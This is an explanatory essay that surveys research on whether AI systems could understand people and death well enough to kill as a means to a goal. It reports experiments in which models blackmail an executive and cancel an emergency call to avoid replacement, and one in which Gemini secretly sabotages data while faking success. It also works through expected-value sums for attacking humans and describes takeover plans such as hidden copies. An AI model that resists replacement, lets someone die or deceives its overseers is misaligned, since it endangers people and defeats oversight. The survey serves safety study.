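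A language model may understand the game even when its description doesn't match the reference. Two people could reasonably describe the same situation in different detail, and Djaffal and colleagues say their measure penalises some of these valid differences. That may be why Claude Opus 5 matched the reference once in 27 attempts and the much older Llama 3.3 did so nine times. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning. The study tests what language models write down, which may differ from what they use internally.

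Omissions from a formal model matter a great deal when a planner relies on it. If the factory AI's model left out the deputy, a planner that made no errors of its own could still conclude that the manager's death would end the plan to replace the AI, when in fact the deputy would carry it out.

There is also direct evidence that larger language models use internal states when they reason. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, editing an internal label changed which drink the model named, just as editing the internal board changed the Othello network's moves.

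### Why some networks have better models than others

Much of the difference comes from the task. In a random Othello game any legal move could come next, so a network that gets the colour of one disc wrong will often make a mistake. Predicting a taxi's shortest route rarely tests whether the rest of the network's map makes sense, and predicting an orbit requires only an ellipse. In Sokoban many mistakes are permanent, so agents that don't look ahead do badly. This pattern fits the theorems about capable agents.

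The accuracy of a network's world model also depends on its training data. The network trained on championship Othello had a less accurate internal board than the one trained on random games, but Karvonen got good results from human chess games once he had millions of them. Variety may matter as much as quantity, because records of competent people doing ordinary things contain little about what happens when someone does something strange. Li, Wang and colleagues kept failed attempts as well as successful ones in their training data, and concluded that a reliable simulator needs training data that covers a broad range of behaviour.

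A small model trained on an environment predicted it better than the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 did from a few examples, so scale alone does not determine how well a model predicts an environment. But large language models are trained on a much wider range of material, including physics textbooks, accident reports and arguments between astronomers. A network trained only on orbits never has to answer a question about force. The failures of networks trained on a single task may therefore lead us to underestimate what large models have learned.

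Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *World Models* notes that reinforcement learning researchers often use the term narrowly, for a learned rule that predicts the next state and reward after an action, while others expect a general simulator that can also answer questions about causes and about what might have happened. The text-environment simulators come close to meeting the narrow definition, and the Sokoban agent meets part of it. The taxi and orbit networks failed because researchers tested them for a model that was coherent as a whole or useful for new problems. Most people couldn't draw an accurate map of their own city either, though most can find a way round a closed street.

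Killing the manager would be very unlike the factory AI's ordinary work, and the weaker models failed in unfamiliar situations. But even with a poor model of the factory as a whole, the AI could correctly predict that a dead manager would sign no more contracts. It could also fail to predict that her deputy would sign in her place, even if its model of the machines were excellent.

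## Evidence on how well AI systems understand people and death

Whether the deputy would carry on with the manager's plan after her death depends on what the deputy believes and wants. Understanding a person here means being able to predict what they believe, want and will do, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Predicting routine behaviour is a weak test of it, because anyone with the manager's calendar can predict that she will be at her desk on Monday. A stronger test is to predict how she would react if she found out that the AI had been deleting her email, because a record of her habits is not enough to work that out.

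### The false-belief test

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known test of theory of mind in 1983. It works like the story of the deputy who moves a contract while the manager is at lunch. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out. When a researcher asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate, most three-year-olds wrongly choose the second cupboard.

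In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's latest language models solved puzzles about false beliefs about as well as young children. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman soon replied that trivial changes to the puzzles made the models fail. In one puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 often passed the original test and failed the altered one. A model that relied on a rule such as "people believe the label" would make this mistake.

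Kosinski published a stricter test in 2024. A research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each task included matching stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get every version right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

The same year, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider set of tests and found that it matched or beat people on those about false beliefs and misdirection. It did badly at recognising when somebody had unknowingly made a tactless remark. Their follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to a conclusion.

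These results met Ullman's specific challenge better than his general one. Language models have read countless stories about people with false beliefs, and probably the tests themselves, so they might still be matching patterns in a way that would fail in a new kind of situation. More recent studies therefore make the model a participant that has to act on what others believe.

### Acting on what others believe

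*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a text game in which people put objects into containers, move them around and leave the room. At the end of a turn, one person must say what a certain container holds, and a correct answer scores a point for their team. Before that, the player may pass, or give up half a point to tell somebody something or ask somebody a question. If a teammate was out of the room when the object moved, the player should tell them. If the teammate saw the move, telling them wastes half a point. Telling an opponent the truth is worse, because it can also help the other team score.

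Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose an action immediately, no model older than GPT-5 beat chance, while the most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. When the models could write out their reasoning first, even older ones did well. The biggest improvement was in cases where the right move was to say nothing. Models that reasoned first also lied to opponents more often and more usefully.

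The pattern of errors suggests that the successful models were tracking beliefs. Their accuracy fell when somebody's knowledge changed more often during the story, but adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect on models that answered immediately. The comparison with people is rough because only ten people took part and Ackerman recruited them through online groups interested in AI alignment.

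*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can create specific beliefs in others. For example, the model might have to make Olivia think that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. It could let her watch the machine arrive in the kitchen, send her out of the room, and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its performance varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Both models and people were less successful at creating false beliefs than true ones.

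Slater and colleagues also asked the models questions about the same beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer. For example, if it succeeded 80% of the time when answering, it would succeed 33% of the time when acting. For GPT-5, they found no clear difference. But the characters in these tasks only watch and go where the model sends them, whereas the manager might wonder why the AI wanted her out of the room.

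The gap is larger when agents must cooperate in a more complicated setting. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed several AI agents in a simulated house, where each could enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. In a typical failure, one agent opened a fridge but never told the agents who needed to know. The tasks were physically possible, since agents could complete them when they all had full information.

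| Average over seven models | Tasks completed | Questions about others' knowledge answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 19% | 19% |
| Hard tasks | 5% | 45% |

No model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what a partner knows without being able to use that knowledge. Their hard tasks support this, but they produced those tasks mainly by building on examples that models had already failed. On the standard tasks, there was on average no gap between answering and acting, and one Gemini model did better at acting (39%) than at answering (28%). The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

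*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against an opponent that adapts. In the game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The AI played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that learned from the AI's choices and anticipated its reactions. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players did. Three older models earned much less, but all three improved when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before choosing, and GPT-4.1 then earned about as much as people. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned to different depths and did better than people.

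Higher earnings in the inspection game did not always reflect better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when it had to predict first, but its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some models may have earned more just because they became harder to predict.

### Predicting what people choose and say

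Games and puzzles have correct answers, but a planner must also predict people's mistakes and preferences. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur to do this. They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, on subjects including gambling, memory and planning.

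Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of roughly 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama (geometric averages, calculated from the published prediction losses). It also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

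Predicting somebody's next choice is easier than predicting a whole sequence, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Suppose somebody chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first pays better until the fiftieth try, and the second pays better after that. The player notices after a few losses and switches. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" is wrong only once. But if the program has to simulate the player by playing the game, it never switches.

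When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. In a second gambling task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues, however, had run Centaur on the same task and reported that it explored about as people do.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system can produce the same outputs as people without any of the same processes. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more enthusiastic, and says the data such models generate is often hard to distinguish from human behaviour.

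For the factory AI, the first criticism matters more than the second. The AI wouldn't need to think as the manager does to predict her, but it would have to predict several of her moves in a row before seeing any of them, and how well Centaur does this is disputed.

Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict individuals' survey answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. The people themselves repeated their answers only 81% of the time two weeks later, so the model matched their answers about 85% as often as they did. When the model was given only basic facts such as a person's age, sex and politics, that relative score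 was about 71%, so the interviews supplied useful information about individuals.

James Bisbee and colleagues reported less encouraging results the same year. They asked ChatGPT to play American voters and rate political and social groups. The average ratings were close to those from real voters, but the simulated answers varied too little, and they changed with small changes in the prompt's wording. A simulation can match a population's average and still predict one manager's answers poorly. Even a good prediction of her survey answers would not establish what she would do under pressure.

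### What success at persuasion shows

Changing a person's mind seems to require some understanding of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further they moved towards the persuader's side than people who had only chatted about something neutral.

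| Persuader | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

The debaters had strong incentives and included four world champions. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate study, the researchers gave people £1 and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

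Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it gave. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

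One explanation the researchers consider is that making more arguments raises the chance that the listener will find one convincing. A persuader can do this without knowing anything about the listener.

The restricted AI still did as well as some of the world's best debaters. But the debaters may not have relied on knowledge of their individual partners either. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

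Experiments that control what an AI knows about its listener give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts reported in 2024 that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to a person's characteristics were, on the whole, no more persuasive than untailored ones. Francesco Salvi and colleagues ran live debates in which GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when it had details such as the age and politics of the person it was debating. A stronger test would be to have the AI predict which of several arguments would persuade a particular person, and then check the prediction.

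Success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence that an AI has a detailed model of the person it persuades, though it is good evidence that the AI can follow a conversation and produce relevant arguments. Those abilities might be enough to influence the manager, but the influence might not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

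### What understanding a death involves

Psychologists who study children divide the concept of death into parts that a child can grasp separately. In a 1984 review, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent listed three: death cannot be reversed, it ends everything a living body does, and it happens to every living thing. Other researchers add a fourth part, what causes death. Most children grasp the first three by about age seven.

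An AI that might use killing as a means would need to know that death is permanent, as well as what its causes and effects are. It might also need to tell killing from letting die. If the manager collapsed, the factory AI could fail to call an ambulance, or cancel one a colleague had already called. She might die either way, but the police and the people who write rules for AI systems might treat the two cases very differently. Researchers have tested some of this knowledge much more than the rest.

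Tests of safety knowledge come closest to measuring whether models know which actions cause death. SafeText, a benchmark from 2022, paired safe and dangerous advice for everyday situations, and the language models of the time had trouble rejecting the dangerous advice. More recently, Yujun Zhou and colleagues built LabSafety Bench, which includes multiple-choice questions and descriptions of realistic laboratory work. A description need not mention an accident, so the model has to work out what could go wrong. None of the models they tested identified more than 70% of the hazards.

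That figure could underestimate what the models know. A model that leaves a toxic gas off its list might still answer correctly if asked whether the gas was deadly. The overall score also doesn't separate lethal hazards from minor ones, so it doesn't measure how well models recognise fatal outcomes that nobody has mentioned.

Tests of causal judgement measure whether a model can identify which event was responsible for a result. If two workers each leave a gas valve open, and either leak alone would have killed a colleague, then each leak was sufficient for the death but neither was necessary. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was about 86% accurate at judging whether causes in short stories were necessary or sufficient. A planner mostly needs to judge sufficiency, because it has to predict whether its action would produce the result.

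In a 2025 study, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, so their answers depended on something like the distinction between killing and letting die. But most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", and their advice could change if the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant acting. The answers are also moral advice, so they don't show whether a model would correctly predict how people respond to each kind of death.

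None of these studies tests whether a model knows that death is permanent or what it stops a person from doing. A simple test could tell the factory AI, without using the word "death", that the coroner has released the manager's body to her family, and then ask who will sign Monday's overtime forms. A current chatbot would very probably answer that somebody else has to. That answer would not show whether an AI would stop sending her the forms while it was scheduling a shift.

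### Knowing that someone is dead and using it

Language models playing a dead person often fail to account for that person's death. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) told four models to play historical figures who had died between 1890 and 1993, then asked them about American presidents. A character should not know who held office after their own death. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined questions about those later presidents only 9.6% of the time and a small Llama model 18.7%, while the other two almost never declined. One model, playing Marie Curie, first replied that it did not know who the 46th president was, but then added that Curie's husband, who had died in 1906, well before she did, had just told her it was Joe Biden.

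When the researchers asked Llama directly whether each figure was dead or alive, it was always right. When it was playing the figure, its accuracy fell to 89%. A probe that read "dead" or "alive" from Llama's internal activity was nearly perfect outside the role and about 85% accurate within it. The role seems to have weakened information that Llama clearly had.

The low rates of declining to answer are weaker evidence that the models misunderstand death than they seem. The instructions told the models to output only the answer, and Bai and colleagues accept that a user might want a character who can discuss later events. The experiment also tests what the dead can know rather than what they can do. A model that lets Marie Curie name a recent president might still predict that a dead manager will not sign contracts.

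Tests of agents in simulated homes are similarly hard to interpret. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, gives such agents hundreds of dangerous household tasks. The most cautious agent refused only about 10% of those that came with detailed instructions. An agent might carry out a dangerous task because it failed to see the danger, or because it saw the danger and followed the instructions anyway. Asking the agent afterwards what could have gone wrong would help to distinguish these cases, though the question itself might alert it to the danger.

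A better test would make success depend on the knowledge. For example, an agent could be responsible for getting a form signed after a message has implied that the usual signatory is dead. If it went straight to her deputy, it would have used the facts that she is dead and therefore can't sign, without anyone asking about either. Simulations in which a model can cancel an emergency call are closer to the factory AI case, but their designers wanted to find out what models choose to do. A model that doesn't cancel the call may still understand what cancelling it would cause.

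## Whether an AI would conclude that killing people serves its goal

An AI could understand people and death well and still conclude that killing people would set back its plans. Whether it reaches that conclusion depends on its goal, how powerful it is, how much it needs people, and what else it could do.

### When an attack would pay

Suppose an AI is running a project worth 100 to it and cares about nothing else. If it leaves people alone, there is a 30% chance that they will shut it down, and then it gets nothing. Leaving them alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70. The AI could instead attack everybody who might shut it down. It would get the full 100 if the attack succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the probability of success is q, attacking has an expected value of 100q, which is higher than 70 only if q is above 0.7.

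This assumes that the project would go just as well without people. If people repair the machines and supply the electricity, and their help accounts for 20 of the 100, a successful attack leaves a project worth only 80. The attack is then worth making only if 80q is more than 70, so q must be above 0.875.

In general, if s is the chance of a shutdown and h is the share of the project's value that depends on people, an attack pays only if

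q > (1 − s) / (1 − h)

When h is at least as large as s, the right-hand side is at least 1, so even an attack that was certain to succeed would not serve the AI's goal. For example, an AI that faced a 30% risk of shutdown but relied on people for 40% of its project would achieve more of its goal by leaving them alone, however strong it was.

The calculation also changes if somebody else would carry on the AI's work. Suppose the company would replace the AI with another system that could bring the project to a value of 80. Leaving people alone is then worth 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, so an attack would need more than a 94% chance of success even if the AI didn't need people.

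Killing one person may remove very little of the risk that an AI will be replaced. Suppose a manager's plan to replace the factory AI has a 30% chance of succeeding, and there is an 80% chance that her deputy would take over the plan if she died. Killing her would only reduce the risk to 24%. If there were also a 25% chance that the police would close the factory after the killing, the AI's expected value would be 100 × 0.76 × 0.75 = 57, which is less than the 70 it gets by leaving her alone.

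An attack must also be worth more to the AI than its other options. If a persuasive report to the company could lower the risk of shutdown from 30% to 10%, sending it would be worth 90. When people's help is worth 20, even a completely successful attack is worth only 80, so no attack would be worth as much as sending the report.

### Strength, dependence and mistakes

A stronger AI is more likely to win a fight with people, but it is also harder for them to shut down and needs them less. The figures in this table are invented.

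| | Risk of shutdown | Value of people's help | Attack's chance of success | Expected value of leaving people alone | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 30% | 90 | 1% | 70 | 0.1 |
| Strong AI | 30% | 20 | 90% | 70 | 72 |
| Far stronger AI | 0.1% | 0 | 99.99% | 99.9 | 99.99 |

The weak AI would be foolish to attack, and the strong one gains 2 by attacking. The far stronger AI gains only 0.09, because people hardly threaten it, and it would gain nothing if its chance of success were 99.8%. So more power does not always make killing more useful. An AI may gain the most from attacking when it is strong enough to win but people could still stop it.

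An AI would have to act on its own estimates, which could be wrong. If the strong AI's real chance of success were 80%, it would expect 72 from the attack but get only 64 on average, so it would have done better to leave people alone. It would make a similar mistake if it overlooked how much it depended on people. An AI could also fail to see that killing people would benefit it, so a poor world model might protect people or endanger them.

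Searching through many plans makes dangerous mistakes more likely. Suppose an AI considers 100 plans of attack, none of which would serve its goal, and has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An AI that knew this could check each promising plan again or require a larger expected benefit before approving one.

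### Why a far stronger AI might kill everyone

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that killing people would be useful to almost any superintelligence that was indifferent to them. He gives two main reasons in an online essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*

One possible reason for an AI to kill people is energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. The sun offers vastly more energy than life on Earth does, but he points out that an AI could take both, as long as living things held more energy than it took to extract. If the AI surrounded the sun with machinery to collect the light, the Earth would freeze, killing people as a side effect.

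Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. He thinks killing people would be easier for an AI than watching them all indefinitely. Suppose the example includes a 10% chance that people build a rival that takes half of what the far stronger AI would have had. Leaving people alone is then worth about 95 instead of 99.9, so the attack looks much better by comparison.

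In the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggest that such an AI might hide copies of itself, build factories that people didn't control and then remove people's ability to interfere, for instance by making sure they couldn't set off nuclear weapons near its equipment. They expect it to favour plans that are fast and that leave few decisions to anybody else. They also doubt that a balance of power among several AIs would protect us, because AIs that had agreed to divide resources among themselves would not want to share them with newcomers.

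But an AI could stop people from building a rival without killing them. For example, it could destroy the chip factories and guard the ruins. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. If so, Soares's second reason supports taking control of people more strongly than it supports killing them.

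A mathematical model that Soares published with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in 2015 makes the argument about resources more precise. The philosopher David Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the model divides the universe into regions and has the AI add up the value of what happens in each. The AI loses nothing by draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to do so if it can get more value from them elsewhere. The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If the AI placed some value on what happens in the region where people live, it would have to weigh that value against what it could gain by draining the region.

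### How much it would cost to spare people

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI would gain very little by killing everyone. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. The main disadvantage of sparing people would be delay, because the AI could not industrialise the Earth as fast as possible while keeping it fit to live on. Christiano guessed that the delay would be about a month.

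The gain in resources is so small that even a very slight preference about people, for or against, would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano observes that most societies would spend far more than that on many things, such as preserving the environment. Whether an AI would have any such preference is a separate question from whether it could use the resources.

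Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thought the most likely cause was war between AIs. Suppose two evenly matched AIs each expect to end up with 50% of the resources, but one could get 90% by stripping the Earth a few days sooner. It would then give up 40% of the resources by sparing people, instead of a billionth. He also thought that a weaker AI, like the one in the middle row of the table, might kill people during a takeover because it had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting.

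Soares replied that he had only meant to explain what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for wars over resources. He also suspects that an AI that cared slightly about something like people might replace us with an altered version that suited it better. Another participant first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered this to about 20%. Both estimates are informed guesses that nobody has the data to check.

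### Trade instead of conflict

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that most AIs would do better to trade with people than to fight them. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a person, theft and violence are poor ways to get paperclips, because people might catch it and switch it off. If the law lets it own property and sign contracts, it can earn money and buy paperclips.

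Barnett draws on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that different aims alone don't explain why rational states go to war. War destroys things, so there is usually an agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting, and they fight when they fail to reach it. The strong AI in the table expects 72 from an attack and 70 from leaving people alone. If people agreed to lower the risk of shutdown to 20%, the AI could expect 80 without a war.

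Such an agreement is hard to keep when one side is growing stronger. An AI that accepts a deal this year because it might lose a fight may be sure of winning next year, so people have little reason to trust its promise unless something still enforces it. People might also promise not to shut the AI down and then shut it down anyway.

A critic of Barnett's view describes an AI that would profit if the people it worked with died in a pandemic. It might decide to release a virus secretly even with a 40% chance of getting caught. In theory, people could pay it not to, but it can't ask for payment without revealing its plan, and anyone who paid once could expect a larger demand later. The critic adds that people would have less and less to offer as AIs improved.

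Barnett answers that people would also become less of an obstacle. A modern state could easily destroy hunter-gatherers, but they almost never stand in the way of anybody's goals. This matches the bottom row of the table, where the far stronger AI gains almost nothing by attacking. The argument works less well for wild animals, since people have killed enormous numbers of them just by clearing forests. Barnett thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and keep agreements. AIs might also maintain a rule against harming weaker agents, since each could expect more advanced AIs to overtake it.

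His case is strongest for AIs that are about as capable as people and that courts can still punish. It is weaker for an AI that nobody could punish and that no longer needed anything people could sell.

### Whether an AI would pursue what is useful

An AI might not kill people even if doing so would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. One is that things such as power would be useful to a wide range of agents, and the other is that many agents will therefore pursue them. For an existential catastrophe, the agents would also have to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

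Like the employee in Carlsmith's example who could steal from her company, Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The numerical example leaves out such values by assuming that the AI cares only about its project.

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 that seems to support the second claim. In a simplified version, an AI can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutting down is best in 6 of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result, that for most ways of assigning rewards it is best to keep more options open. They conjecture that agents that maximize reward would tend to gather resources at other agents'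 expense.

Thorstad objects that designers could reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with a large group of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the AI can move among but never leave. If there were ten of these, the highest reward would fall in the harmless group 10 times in 13, so most assignments of rewards would lead the AI to count sheep. An intelligent AI would probably see that all ten were much like being switched off, but if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

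He makes a similar point about people. Somebody who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If the values of these acts were shuffled at random, a crime would usually be the best choice, but we can't infer from this how likely a decent person is to commit one. People get their values from genes and upbringing, and AIs get theirs from training, so the number of harmful goals an AI could have had doesn't establish how likely it is to have one.

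Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. If so, killing people would be less useful to it. But most of Thorstad's argument concerns what an AI would do rather than what it would know.

His standard may also be too demanding. He asks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems do so. If companies ran thousands of different systems, it would not be enough for most of them to behave well.

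To show that language models understand why some goals have limits, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that has a task, tools and an obstacle may not act as it says it would in a conversation.

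### The trapped executive

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put 16 language models from several companies in that position. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the set-up. Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company. It usually had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, and could read the company's messages and send its own. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Five leading models from different companies tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs.

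In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. An automatic call to emergency services went through the AI, which could cancel it. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, this power was intended for drills. On average, the models cancelled the call about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

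Some models wrote down their reasons. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that cancelling the alert was severe but would guarantee that the executive couldn't replace the model. GPT-4.5 wrote that it had to stop the dispatch "to prevent Kyle's rescue" so that its America-focused work could continue. These explanations contain all four pieces of knowledge needed to kill someone as a means to a goal, from who the executive was to how his death would serve that goal.

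As Salib notes, a model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted. How the models behaved under different conditions is better evidence. When nothing threatened them or conflicted with their goals, they never attempted blackmail and leaked company secrets in only one run. This comparison doesn't cover the emergency call scenario, but it suggests that the models did harm because it served a purpose.

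The study shows less about whether a model would discover by itself that killing someone serves its goal. The emails identified the man responsible for replacing the model, and in some versions of the blackmail scenario they also showed that his colleagues had failed to change his mind, so the models only had to put the facts together. They may also have reasoned badly, because a company that found out its AI had cancelled a real emergency call would probably switch it off.

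Some models blackmailed the executive even when told that their replacement would have the same goals. A model pursuing only those goals would have had little to gain from blackmail. VentureBeat reports that some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others doubted that the replacement would share their goals.

Anthropic deliberately made the scenario extreme to test whether the models had any limits. *Agentic Misalignment* itself called the scenario "highly improbable", as *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes. Salib accepts that the researchers designed their scenarios to leave few alternatives to harm, and expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how often an AI in an ordinary office would let somebody die. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, told VentureBeat that restrictions on what today's systems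 may do would generally prevent such actions.

The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests. When the researchers told Claude to consider whether it was being tested before it acted, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. Salib infers that AIs might behave worse in the real world than in experiments. This is possible, but the runs where Claude thought the scenario was real may have differed in other ways, and nobody has tested the emergency call scenario outside a simulation.

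### Newer models in the same situation

*From 8B to Frontier*, an online report that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a repeat of the experiment on 22 models, including several from 2026. Ten of them were tested on the trapped-executive scenario, with 100 runs per model under each set of instructions. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the responses. The table gives the results under the standard instructions.

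| Model | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% |
| Ministral 8B | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% |

GPT-5.5 considered taking advantage of the emergency in 68% of its responses but never cancelled the call. This is direct evidence for Thorstad's distinction, since a model can notice that a death would be useful and still not cause it. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed the executive in 71% of runs but cancelled the call in only 4%, so its willingness to blackmail was a poor predictor of its willingness to cancel the call. Adding an instruction not to endanger human safety reduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's cancellation rate from 91% to between 10% and 13%. The instruction added no information about what cancelling the call would do, so it probably changed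 the model's choice and not its knowledge.

The low rates may reflect better safety training, or models recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* credits the training, and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in Anthropic's version of the test. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenarios as tests in the repeat experiment, and a reader suggested that this might be why it behaved so well. In a document quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it would not publish Haiku 4.5's full results on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing somebody for a crime. The model had remarked so often that it was in a test that Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

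These scenarios are also well known, so newer models may have been trained on text about them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and leaking scenarios, but not the lethal one, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new simulations, none involving a killing. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment ordered by its fictional employers. It reasoned that if it openly cancelled the experiment, the researchers would notice and restart it, so it secretly replaced a data file with zeros and let the experiment appear to succeed. Its prediction of how people would react led it to deceive them, and harming them would have gained it nothing more. Lynch and colleagues warn that their results don't show how common such behaviour is, because they went looking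 for failures, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

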